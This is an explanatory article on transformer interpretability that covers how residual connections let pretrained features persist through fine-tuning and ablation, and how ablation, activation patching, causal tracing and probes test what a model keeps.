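# How Pretrained Features Survive Fine-Tuning and Ablation in Transformers: The Role of Residual Connections

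## The residual stream and what it means for a feature to persist

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector. This addition is the residual connection, and the running total at each token position is the residual stream.

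Developers first train a transformer on a very large body of general text, then train it further, usually for much less time, so that it follows instructions or refuses certain requests. Researchers also delete a layer or silence part of one to learn what that part did. Much of the original learning often survives both kinds of change, partly because of residual connections. The questions are what remains after someone removes or retrains a component, how it still reaches the output, and how an experimenter would know. The answers matter to anyone who relies on further training to remove a dangerous ability, or on a deletion experiment to show what a component does.

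### The block update

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe each layer as two additions. Let x(l) be the stream at one token position as it enters layer l. The attention block adds its output first. The feed-forward block, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), then adds its own:

m(l) = x(l) + Attention(x(l))

x(l+1) = m(l) + MLP(m(l))

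A transformer layer computes x(l+1) = x(l) + Attention(x(l)) + MLP(m(l)), where m(l) = x(l) + Attention(x(l)). The old state x(l) is added without being multiplied by a weight matrix. If an experimenter replaces the attention output with zeros, the update becomes x(l+1) = x(l) + MLP(x(l)), and whatever earlier layers had put into x(l) is still there. Without the residual term, the MLP would then receive only zeros.

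Attention moves information between token positions through several heads that run in parallel. Each head gives a weight to every position up to the current one, multiplies the stream at those positions by a matrix, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at the current position. The MLP works on one position at a time. Its first weight matrix compares the stream with many learned patterns, and a nonlinear function turns each match into a number, the activation of one neuron. Each neuron then adds its own fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream.

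Current models also normalize the input to each block but leave the stream itself unnormalized. LayerNorm, the older method, subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. RMSNorm, which many newer models use, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each item in the vocabulary. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

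Every component adds its output to the stream, so the final state is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of every head and MLP. Because the unembedding is linear, multiplying each term by it separately shows how much a single head raised or lowered the logit of, say, "Paris". That contribution is the head's direct effect. Its total effect also includes the changes its output causes in what later components add. To trace those influences, one can expand the sum further into paths through chains of components.

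Normalization makes this accounting of each component's contribution approximate. Ferrando and colleagues note that LayerNorm is a linear map plus a constant only when the standard deviation is held fixed, and deleting a component changes the standard deviation. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) leave normalization out of their analysis on the grounds that it changes the magnitude of an update but not its direction. That is reasonable for working out what a component writes, but it is a weaker basis for predicting how large the effect of deleting it will be.

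The view of the stream as a shared channel comes largely from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), a study of very small models at the AI company Anthropic. The stream does no processing of its own. Components "read" from it by multiplying it by a weight matrix and "write" to it by adding a vector. Different components can use different subspaces, or sets of directions, without disturbing one another. Information that one layer adds stays in its subspace until another layer removes it.

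Information in the residual stream persists by default, but later layers do seem to remove some of it. The same researchers saw hints that some neurons and heads clear space by reading a piece of information and writing its negative. Space is scarce because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1.

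Some recent models no longer fit the equation. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek-AI describes a design with several parallel residual streams for each token. Its update is X(l+1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l)), where F is the layer, A combines the streams into one input vector, and C distributes the output among them. The old state now passes through a matrix, B, which mixes the streams with one another. DeepSeek-AI restricts B to non-negative entries whose rows and columns each sum to 1, which stops the mixing from amplifying the signal. Because the columns sum to 1, B leaves the total across the streams unchanged, although differences between streams can fade.

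Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type with four streams. They set two streams to zero at a given layer, which shifted the output distribution, then restored one of them and measured how much of the shift this reversed. The average was between 58 and 84 per cent, depending on the pair, so the streams had a good deal in common. Peng and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream. Results from ordinary transformers need to be tested again in models like these.

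### Features, and the components that write them

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French or a statement being true. Most research in this area starts from the linear representation hypothesis, under which each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the feature's strength is the size of the residual stream's component along that direction. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, sentiment and refusal among the concepts that researchers have tied to directions in the residual stream, in some cases by intervening on the direction as well as reading it.

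*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives each feature two vectors, u for representation and w for recovery, because storing a feature and reading it are separate operations. A component writes the feature by adding a multiple of u to the residual stream, and a later component reads it by taking the dot product w·x, where x is the stream's current state. If a layer in between adds a vector d, the reading becomes w·x + w·d, so it stays the same exactly when w·d is zero. A feature can therefore persist through dozens of layers, provided that what they add is orthogonal to w.

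In practice, w·d is seldom exactly zero. A model represents far more features than its stream has dimensions, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed in small artificial networks that this can work when the feature directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes little trouble while only a few features are active at once, but it complicates measurement. A direction estimated from a limited set of examples may pick up other properties that happen to occur in the same examples, as *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes. Comparing a feature's direction before and after fine-tuning means comparing two such estimates. A single direction also doesn't suit every feature, as the title of *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) states.

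A component is a piece of the network with its own weights, such as a head, a neuron or a whole layer, while a feature is a pattern in the vectors that components produce. Components and features do not match one to one. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*), and several components may write the same feature.

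Ablation, the practice of replacing a component's output with a value meant to carry no information about the input, can weaken a feature without changing the model's behaviour. Suppose one head adds 2u to the stream, another adds 1u, and a later layer responds whenever its reading of the feature exceeds 0.5. With w·u equal to 1, the reading is 3. Ablating the stronger head lowers it to 1, which is still above the threshold, so the later layer responds as before.

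### How training changes the weights

Pretraining produces a base model by adjusting all of a model's weights so that the model assigns high probability to each next token in a large corpus. DeepSeek-AI pretrained the models in *DeepSeek-V4* on 32 to 33 trillion tokens.

Supervised fine-tuning continues training on prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. *Train Small, Infer Large* (2025) defines the fine-tuning loss as the cross-entropy between the predicted logits and those answers, so fine-tuning has a similar objective to pretraining and differs mainly in its data.

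Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a separate reward model on people's choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes this method as close to ordinary supervised learning.

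Developers now apply these methods in sequence. For its V4 models, DeepSeek-AI trained separate experts in areas such as mathematics and coding, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the experts' output distributions. The term "fine-tuned" therefore covers very different amounts and kinds of change, and a finding about one light round of supervised training may not hold for a model produced by all these stages.

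Any of these stages can update every weight or train only a small addition to the weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, the most common way to do the latter. It freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to W, so the layer computes Wx + BAx. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts at zero, so the adapted model is initially identical to the base model, and that BA can be merged into W after training, so the adapted model takes no extra computation to run.

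LoRA leaves the pretrained weights unchanged until the adapters are merged into them, but it changes the inputs those weights receive. An adapter in layer 3 changes what that layer adds to the residual stream, so the frozen matrices in layer 10 operate on a different vector.

### Four senses of persistence

Claims that a feature "survives" ablation or fine-tuning can mean any of four things, each with its own test.

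| Sense | What the experimenter checks |
|---|---|
| In the weights | Do the weights that compute the feature have the same values as in the base model? |
| Decodable | Can a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, recover the property? |
| Used | Does changing the feature inside the model change the output? |
| Quick to relearn | Does a lost ability return after little training, compared with a model that never had it? |

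Weights are easy to compare, and the differences can be informative. When Dar and colleagues fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 to classify film reviews and translated the weight changes into vocabulary items, they got words that express sentiment about films. But unchanged weights guarantee little about behaviour, because a neuron that keeps its pretrained weights will still contribute nothing if its input no longer contains the pattern it responds to.

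Information can also be decodable from the residual stream without the model using it to answer. Probing measures whether information is available in a representation, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses. The residual stream holds more information than the next-token prediction reveals. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a linear probe on the final-layer residual stream to predict the correct answer, using only trials on which the model had picked a wrong one. In one condition, with about 50 candidates, the probe was correct 73.9 per cent of the time, roughly 37 times chance. Since the probe was trained on the last layer's output, the information had reached the end of the network, and the failure lay in the readout, the computation that turns represented information into an answer.

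A probe can succeed by relying on features that have little effect on the model's own decision. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The researchers ranked the dictionary's features by how heavily a probe relied on them, and again by how strongly the model's preference between "True" and "False" responded to small changes in them. Many of the features the probe weighted heavily had little effect on the answer. The second ranking uses gradients, which approximate the effect of an intervention, so it is suggestive evidence of which features the model uses, not a direct test.

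A probe's accuracy can also fall while the mechanism the model depends on still works. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. To choose the right closing bracket, these models must attend to the most recent bracket still open. On sequences unlike the training data, that attention stayed nearly perfect, while probes for nesting depth and for distance became less accurate. An experimenter who tracked only the depth probe would have reported a loss and missed that the attention still worked.

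Quick relearning is the hardest of the four to interpret. An ability may return after a few training steps because the old weights are still in place and only the readout had changed. It may also return because the model has enough related skill to learn the task afresh, even if little of the original mechanism survived. Recovery takes the same time in both cases, so telling them apart requires looking inside the model and comparing it with one that never had the ability.

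## How a feature travels past later layers

A feature that layer 3 writes to the residual stream can reach layer 30 even if the 26 layers in between do nothing to preserve it, because each of them only adds to the stream. Their additions determine whether later components can still use the feature.

### From a stack of layers to a sum of paths

Each output in the sum that makes up the final stream also depends on what earlier components wrote. To show the individual routes, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, take three layers that do nothing except multiply by a matrix. Without residual connections, the output is a single product, W3W2W1x(0). With them it is (I + W3)(I + W2)(I + W1)x(0), where I is the identity matrix, and multiplying this out gives eight terms:

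x(3) = x(0) + W1x(0) + W2x(0) + W3x(0) + W2W1x(0) + W3W1x(0) + W3W2x(0) + W3W2W1x(0)

Each term is a path that goes through some layers and around the rest. A stack of L such layers has 2^L paths, which is why some researchers describe a residual network as an ensemble of many short networks. Setting W2 to zero removes the four terms that contain it and leaves the other four unchanged.

Elhage and colleagues apply the same expansion to transformers that have attention but no MLPs. They leave out normalization and fix each head's attention weights at their values on a given text, which makes the rest of the computation linear. A one-layer model then has one path through each head and a direct path, W_U·W_E, from the embedding matrix W_E to the unembedding matrix W_U. The direct path carries no information between positions, so it can only raise or lower the logits of tokens according to how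 often they follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". A two-layer model also has paths on which a second-layer head moves what a first-layer head wrote.

The expansion also gives a measure of how strongly two distant components connect. Multiplying an early layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, and this product doesn't depend on how many layers lie between the two.

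MLPs complicate this because they are nonlinear. An MLP's output for a sum of vectors is generally not the sum of its outputs for each vector, so its output can't be split neatly by where each part of the input came from. Each layer's output is still added to the residual stream, but removing one early vector changes what later layers add. Virtual weights therefore show that a connection is available, but not how much of the signal gets through on a particular input.

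### What can happen to a written vector

Suppose a component writes a feature of size 4 along the direction u, and the stream's norm (its length as a vector) is then 10. If later layers add only vectors orthogonal to u, the feature keeps its size of 4 however long the stream becomes. But each block normalizes its input before computing, so once the stream's norm has grown to 40, the feature's share of the normalized vector is 4/40, or 0.1, down from 4/10, or 0.4. Fifteen updates of norm 10 are enough to produce this growth if they are orthogonal to the stream and to one another, since 10² + 15 × 10² = 40².

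A later component with unchanged weights now receives a quarter of the original signal. Weights four times as large would restore the full signal, but would also amplify any interference from overlapping features fourfold.

Dilution leaves the feature in place, but a later component can cancel it by writing −4u, which brings its size to zero. A feature can also reach the end of the network at full size but no longer have any effect. This can happen when later layers compute a new version of the same property along a different direction, and the layers after them read only the new version.

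### How fast the stream grows

Heimersheim and Turner (2023) measured dilution in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*. They ran dozens of prompts through GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, and found that the stream's norm grew by about 4.5 per cent per layer between layers 5 and 41. Over those 36 layers the norm increases almost fivefold, so if layer 5 wrote a vector and no later layer changed it, the vector's share of the norm would fall to about a fifth of its original value.

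Much of this growth seems to come from the weights. The norms of the matrices that determine what attention heads copy rose with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random normalized vectors to the MLPs, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 also grew with depth at the rate seen in normal use. However, these outputs were much larger than the real ones, and the researchers only partly worked out why.

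Heimersheim and Turner's favoured explanation is that normalization makes an old feature hard to cancel but easy to overshadow. In the example above, a component that multiplies its normalized reading by −10 writes −4 when the stream's norm is 10, which cancels the feature exactly. At norm 40, the same component writes −1 and leaves 3. To cancel the feature every time, it would have to predict the norm, which normalization has removed from its input. They present this explanation as a guess. Norms fell in places in some models from the research group EleutherAI, which suggests that cancellation is sometimes feasible.

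*LayerRoPE* (2026) describes the growth of the residual stream's norm with depth as well known in transformers that normalize each block's input. The effect on earlier features depends on whether later layers' updates grow as fast as the stream. In GPT-2 XL they did, and older features' share of the stream shrank at a steady rate. Figliolia and Millidge argue that in many models later updates grow more slowly than the stream. Training usually penalizes large weights, and normalization removes the stream's norm from a layer's input, so the layer can match its updates to that norm only on average. The accumulated stream then becomes much larger than each new update, and late layers hardly change its direction. Dar and colleagues likewise cite observations that the last layers often barely update the stream.

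An early feature loses less in a model like that. If every update in the example has norm 10, the first 15 updates cut the feature's share from 0.4 to 0.1, and the next 16 reduce it only to 0.07.

Layers can still be active when the residual stream changes slowly. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) estimates how many statistically distinguishable states the stream passes through. In models with 7 billion or more parameters, the count was below 5 per cent of the number of layers. The paper attributes this to updates that resemble one another and warns against concluding that the model uses only a few of its layers.

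Figliolia and Millidge built an alternative that stores the stream's norm separately. It removes the part of each layer's output that is parallel to the stream and rescales the rest, so every layer can turn the stream's direction by a controlled amount. The standard models reached norms up to 120 times larger. The altered model trained to a lower loss, and its advantage grew with depth. At least in those experiments, the standard stream's tendency to shield early content from late layers made the loss worse.

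### Erasure by later components

In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) measured cancellation in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They tracked how much of each component's output b remained in later states a of the stream using the projection ratio, (a·b)/‖b‖². A ratio of 1 means that the stream still contains all of b, and a ratio of 0 means that nothing is left along b's direction.

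For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 until the third layer's attention block, where it dropped to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that block wrote in the opposite direction, and together they removed about 91 per cent of the first head's output. The researchers then subtracted that output from the vectors the six heads copy from and left the rest of the stream unchanged. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to the first head's output.

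Erasure can make direct logit attribution misleading. This method uses the unembedding to calculate a component's direct effect on the logits, and it assumes that the vector the component writes lasts to the end. On a sentence about something being on the top or the bottom of a cupboard, the method showed the early head pushing the prediction towards "bottom". The result stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues gave the head unrelated text as input, so the head can't have been using the sentence. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61 per cent of the early head's apparent contribution to the logits. They also counteract ablation, because their output changes when the vector they normally cancel is missing.

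Janiak and colleagues confirmed that erasure happens, but they studied only one head in one small model, so their result can't establish how common erasure is in large models. That head's apparent contribution also hardly varied with the text, which they found unusual, and a nearly constant vector is probably easier to erase than most.

### Carried forward or computed again

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream*, an informal study posted online, tried to follow individual features from layer to layer. It applied a sparse autoencoder to the residual stream at every layer, set one dictionary feature at a time to zero, and recorded which features changed in the next layer. For the text "Copyright (C", the strongest effects formed chains of features with the same meaning, such as being inside brackets. Zeroing the bracket chain in a different sentence cut the probability of a closing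 bracket from 42.2 per cent to roughly zero. Zeroing a control chain, with the same number of features in the same layers, lowered the probability by 3 percentage points.

In two further checks, zeroing everything except the chains turned the model's output into nonsense, and zeroing chain features on random web text had effects that looked like noise. The chains may also have a simpler explanation. A vector that no layer changes will appear in the next layer's dictionary too, so removing it early also removes it later, whether or not any component maintains it.

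More recent experiments show that later layers often rebuild a property. *From Edges to Depth* (2026) examines a vision transformer that represents how far away the parts of an image are. The researchers swapped the stream's value along a single depth direction and measured how much of the effect remained in later layers. If the stream only carried the value forward, nearly all of the effect should have remained. A swap at layer 8 kept 76 per cent of its effect one layer later and 18 per cent by layer 12, while a swap at layer 1 kept 12 per cent after one layer. The paper concludes that later blocks partly overwrite the depth signal and recompute it from the rest of the stream.

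*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports an even quicker recovery. The researchers applied LEACE to the output of one block to remove whatever a linear probe could use to predict an astronomical object's spatial extent. Before the erasure, a probe explained about 90 per cent of the variance in spatial extent, and afterwards almost none. One attention layer later, it explained 0.909 of the variance, compared with 0.912 in the unmodified model. Enough information had survived in another form for that layer to restore the linear version. The erasure also made redshift harder to decode, and the model had recovered only about half of that loss by the end of the encoder.

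Detecting a feature with probes at layers 3 and 30 doesn't show that the same vector persisted between them. A better test is to change the vector at layer 3 and measure the effect on the vector at layer 30.

Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers*, ask more generally whether the stream loses all variation along any direction as depth increases. They collect the stream's vectors for many tokens at one layer into a matrix and compute its smallest singular value, which measures variation along the direction where the vectors vary least. If this value reached zero, a linear readout could no longer separate tokens that differed only in that direction. They prove that residual connections keep the value from falling below its level in the input embeddings, mainly on the condition that no layer's output cancels the input along the weakest direction.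 They note that trained networks need not meet this condition, so they checked 14 pretrained language and vision models.

With text-only input, 12 of the 14 models met the bound. Both exceptions were versions of Gemma 4, Google's family of open models that also process images. The dip in the smaller one disappeared when the input included images and audio. The larger, Gemma 4-31B, still had a nearly flat direction. The researchers traced the collapse to its MLPs but couldn't explain why training had produced it.

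These results show that the stream rarely loses a whole direction, which doesn't mean that old content survives. In Pythia-1B, a small research model, the smallest singular value reached up to about 200 times its level in the embeddings during the forward pass. Later layers must have added most of that variation, and the measure doesn't distinguish it from the variation already in the embeddings.

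*Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) searches the weights for lasting channels. In LLaMA-2-7B, one residual stream dimension stands out in the attention output matrices of all 32 layers. The paper calls such dimensions candidate channels. The caution is appropriate because repeated writing to a dimension could replace old information as easily as reinforce it.

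### Stable regions of the stream

Even a vector that arrives intact may make no difference to the output, because small changes in the stream can have little effect on what later layers compute. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) recorded the stream after the first layer for two prompts and moved in steps from one state to the other. At each step they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final state had shifted. With dissimilar prompts, the final state barely moved at first, then jumped, then settled again. With similar prompts, it changed at a fairly even rate, which the researchers interpret as both prompts lying in the same stable region.

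They call the flat stretches stable regions. In Qwen2 and OLMo models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training. Preliminary checks on several other model families gave similar results, though Gemma was a notable exception. Randomly initialized models also have residual connections but responded almost linearly, so the flat stretches must come from what the layers learn in training.

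An unchanged output after a small intervention may therefore mean only that the stream stayed within its region, whatever happened to the feature.

### What the skip connection itself contributes

A layer without a skip connection could, in principle, learn to copy its input to its output while adding something new. Mijoski and Karbevski (2026), in *Can an MLP Absorb Its Skip Connection Exactly?*, ask whether an MLP of the same width could do this exactly, so that MLP₁(x) = x + MLP₂(x) for every x. They prove that the gated MLPs used in most current language models can't, whatever their weights. Each gated neuron multiplies two quantities that both shrink towards zero with the input, so halving a very small input cuts the MLP's output to about a quarter, whereas a copy of the input would halve.

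Older MLPs with ReLU or GELU neurons can reproduce the skip connection's effect in their own weights only if some subset of the neurons has output and input weights whose product is exactly −I, which almost no choice of weights satisfies. Adding as many neurons as the stream has dimensions generally makes this possible, because GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = z, so two neurons with opposite input and output weights can pass a number through unchanged.

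The proofs cover only exact equality in MLPs without bias terms, so a layer without a skip might still copy its input closely enough in practice. Mijoski and Karbevski cite mixed results from vision transformers. In one study, attention failed to train without its skip, while the MLP got worse only gradually. In another, careful initialization made training stable with no skips at all. Networks can evidently learn without skips, but every layer's weights then have to preserve whatever later layers need, and damage to one layer affects everything that passes through it.

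The skip connection also matters less when a model has another route around its layers. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes a model whose layers can retrieve earlier layers' outputs from a separate memory. Removing the skip connection worsened the model's evaluation score from about 2.60 to 2.66 (lower is better). Keeping the residual stream but feeding each layer only what it retrieved from memory gave a worse score of 2.73.

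DeepSeek-V4's parallel streams belong to a family of designs called hyper-connections, in which the differences between streams can fade quickly. If the mixing matrix keeps 95 per cent of each of two streams and exchanges the remaining 5 per cent, the difference between them shrinks by a tenth at every layer, and only about 4 per cent of it is left after 30 layers. By then, a feature that a component wrote to one stream has spread almost evenly over both, so a later component that relies on the difference between them gets very little signal.

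Addition lets a feature pass a layer, but whether it does depends on what the other layers have learned to write. *Multi-Stream Residual Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives a clear example in a 337-million-parameter model with two streams. The middle layers did nearly all their reading and writing on one stream. The other received 6 per cent of the reading and 3 per cent of the writing, hardly mixed with the busier stream, and stayed close to its state after the first layers. Late layers then began to use it again.

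## How ablation, patching and probes test what remains

Ablation and patching overwrite some of a model's activations while it processes a text, whereas a probe only classifies them. A clear result from any of these methods can still lead to the wrong conclusion about what the model has kept. Ablation results depend heavily on the value the experimenter inserts.

### Four ways to silence a component

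Suppose an attention head writes 4 along some direction when the text is in English and 6 when it is in French, and the two languages are equally common. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with 0. This removes the information about the language, but it also gives later layers a value the head never produced in training. Mean ablation inserts 5, the head's average over a set of texts, which is closer to the values the head normally writes. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another text chosen at random. The head does produce this value, but half the time it belongs to the wrong language. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) adds a fourth method, optimal ablation, which uses gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage to the model's predictions.

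They distinguish two sources of damage. Deletion is the loss of what the component contributed about this particular text. Spoofing is harm from the inserted value, which can make later layers treat the text as a different one, or can clash with what other components have written and produce activations that never arose in training. If resampling gives an English text the value 6, it replaces a correct signal with a false one.

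None of the four inserted values depends on the text under test, so all four methods delete the same information. If one method does more damage than another, the extra damage must come from spoofing. Let g(a) be the model's average loss when the component always outputs a. The loss under resample ablation is the average of g over the values the component actually produces. The loss under optimal ablation is the minimum of g, which can't be higher than that average.

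Li and Janson compared ablation methods in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model completes with "John". For the median head or MLP, optimal ablation did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 per cent as much as resample ablation and 33.0 per cent as much as mean ablation. By this measure, almost nine-tenths of the median component's apparent importance under zero ablation came from the choice of zero as the replacement value.

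*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) likewise found that more components had to be kept to maintain a model's performance when the rest were set to zero. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument for using values from real inputs, because mean values are also too far from anything the model can produce. In Li and Janson's results, though, resampling values from real inputs generally did more damage than using the mean, so realistic values can still disrupt the model.

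Mean and optimal ablation have a different weakness. They replace a component's output with a constant fitted to a set of texts, and that constant keeps whatever the texts have in common. Every sentence in the test above ends with a name. A component that signals "a name comes next" would write much the same vector each time, so replacing that vector with its average would change almost nothing. The component would seem unimportant on this task however much the model relied on it. Experimenters can also blend the real output with the replacement in varying proportions to measure how the effect changes with the degree of ablation.

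### Patching in two directions

Activation patching inserts a more specific value, an activation saved from a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwriting one activation with the saved version, and measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this for every layer or head shows where the model handles the landmark.

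What the map shows depends on the other prompt. Patching from an Italian translation of the Colosseum prompt would pick out components that respond to the language. Components that respond the same way to both prompts, such as any that signal the answer is a place, won't appear on the map even if the model can't answer without them.

Experimenters can patch activations in either direction. Noising inserts an activation from the altered prompt into a run on the original prompt, to test whether the original activation was necessary for the right answer. Denoising inserts an activation from the original prompt into a run on the altered prompt, to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the right answer.

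Corrupting a component in the clean run and restoring it in the corrupted run can give opposite results about whether it matters. Suppose components A and B each write 1 along the same direction for the Colosseum prompt and 0 for the Louvre prompt. A later component, C, produces the answer "Rome" if it reads at least 1 along that direction. Either A or B is enough, so this is an OR circuit. In the clean run, C reads 2. Corrupting either A or B alone lowers the reading to 1, and the model still answers "Rome". In the corrupted run, C reads 0. Restoring A alone raises the reading to 1, and the model answers "Rome" again.

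If C needs a reading of 2 instead, the circuit becomes an AND. Corrupting A alone now removes the answer, and if both A and B are corrupted, restoring only A does not bring it back.

C reads 1 in all these patched runs. If a reading of 1 is enough, the answer survives when A is corrupted and returns when A is restored. If it isn't enough, the answer disappears when A is corrupted and stays missing when A is restored. So in each circuit, only one direction of patching detects A. It is easy to get the pairing of directions and circuits backwards, as a figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, does when it matches the corruption of a clean run with OR circuits and sufficiency.

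OR circuits cause the most trouble for claims about persistence. An experimenter who ablates components A and B separately and sees no change either time might conclude that neither carries the feature, even though each carries enough of it to produce the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda compare OR circuits to backup heads, which become active when another head fails. Ablating both components at once would reveal their role, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so there are 10,296 pairs to test.

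The choice of output metric can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers, because each component adds to the residual stream and so, roughly, to the logits. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But a patch that merely damages the model can also improve the logit difference. In a corrupted run, the wrong answer usually has the higher logit, and the damage lowers that logit, which looks like partial recovery.

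### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used restoration to look for the places where GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs for each prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the experimenter records every activation and the probability p of the right answer, "Seattle".
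2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", and the probability falls to p₀.
3. In the restoration run, the experimenter repeats the corrupted run but resets the residual stream at one layer and one token position to its clean value. The probability is now p₁.

The noise has a total effect of p − p₀, and the restored state has an indirect effect of p₁ − p₀. These terms come from causal mediation analysis and describe the route from the subject to the answer. Later layers can respond to the restored state, so its "indirect effect" includes their responses, as a component's total effect does.

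Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points. The restored state contains everything that earlier layers had written at that position, so layer 15 didn't necessarily supply the fact.

Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. Restoring a single layer's output has little effect, so experimenters usually restore several neighbouring layers together, which makes it harder to tell which layer is responsible.

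In a further test, the researchers restored an earlier state while keeping the MLPs at the subject token fixed at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that the MLPs in between turn information about the subject into a fact about it.

The result also depends on how the input is corrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda note that with slightly weaker noise, the model can sometimes still give the right answer. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant in place of the noisy subject. At the last token of the prompt, restoring the attention outputs of layers 30 to 34 recovered 42.6 per cent of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2 per cent under noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7 per cent, compared with 7.0 per cent under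 noise. Some of the diffuse effect in the original maps apparently came from the noise.

### Path patching and direct effects

Path patching confines a change to one route, whereas an ordinary patch changes the input to every later component that reads the stream. Suppose an experimenter wants to measure the direct effect of component A on a later component B. A writes a in the clean run and a′ in the corrupted run. B's clean input is the stream x, a sum that includes a. The experimenter gives B the input x − a + a′ and keeps the outputs of all components between A and B at their clean values, so B responds only to the change that comes directly from A. Applying the same change only at the unembedding measures A's direct effect on the logits.

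Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish two cases that look the same under ordinary patching. In the first, component A affects the answer only through component B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, while B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens the effect.

In the second arrangement, direct and total effects differ. Suppose A adds 3 to the logit for "Rome", and B responds to A by subtracting 1. A's direct effect is 3. Ablating A also removes B's response, so the logit falls by only 2, which is A's total effect. An experiment therefore has to measure both effects to show what A wrote and how much the model loses without it.

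### Controls for probes

Besides picking up information that the model doesn't use, a probe can pick up information that the model didn't compute. Since the residual stream starts from the token embedding, even a probe at layer 20 may draw on the raw text. A probe for French, for example, could simply recognize French words.

One control is to train the same probe on the token embeddings, which shows how well the property can be predicted from the words alone. Another is to train it on a randomly initialized copy of the model, whose untrained layers still mix information between words. If the probe is clearly more accurate on the trained model than in both controls, that is evidence that training made the property easier to decode from the model's representations.

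Claims that a feature survived fine-tuning also require applying the base model's probe to the fine-tuned model without retraining it. This tests whether the old direction still predicts the property. A new probe trained on the fine-tuned model may find the property along a different direction, so the information can be available even if the old representation is gone.

Patching between two models needs a baseline for the same reason. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) copied a hidden state from a model trained on facts about invented authors into a model that had never seen those facts. The second model then predicted every answer token correctly, but it had predicted 61 per cent of them without the copied state, presumably because grammar and context make many of them easy to guess. Only the remaining 39 percentage points count as knowledge that the state carried over.

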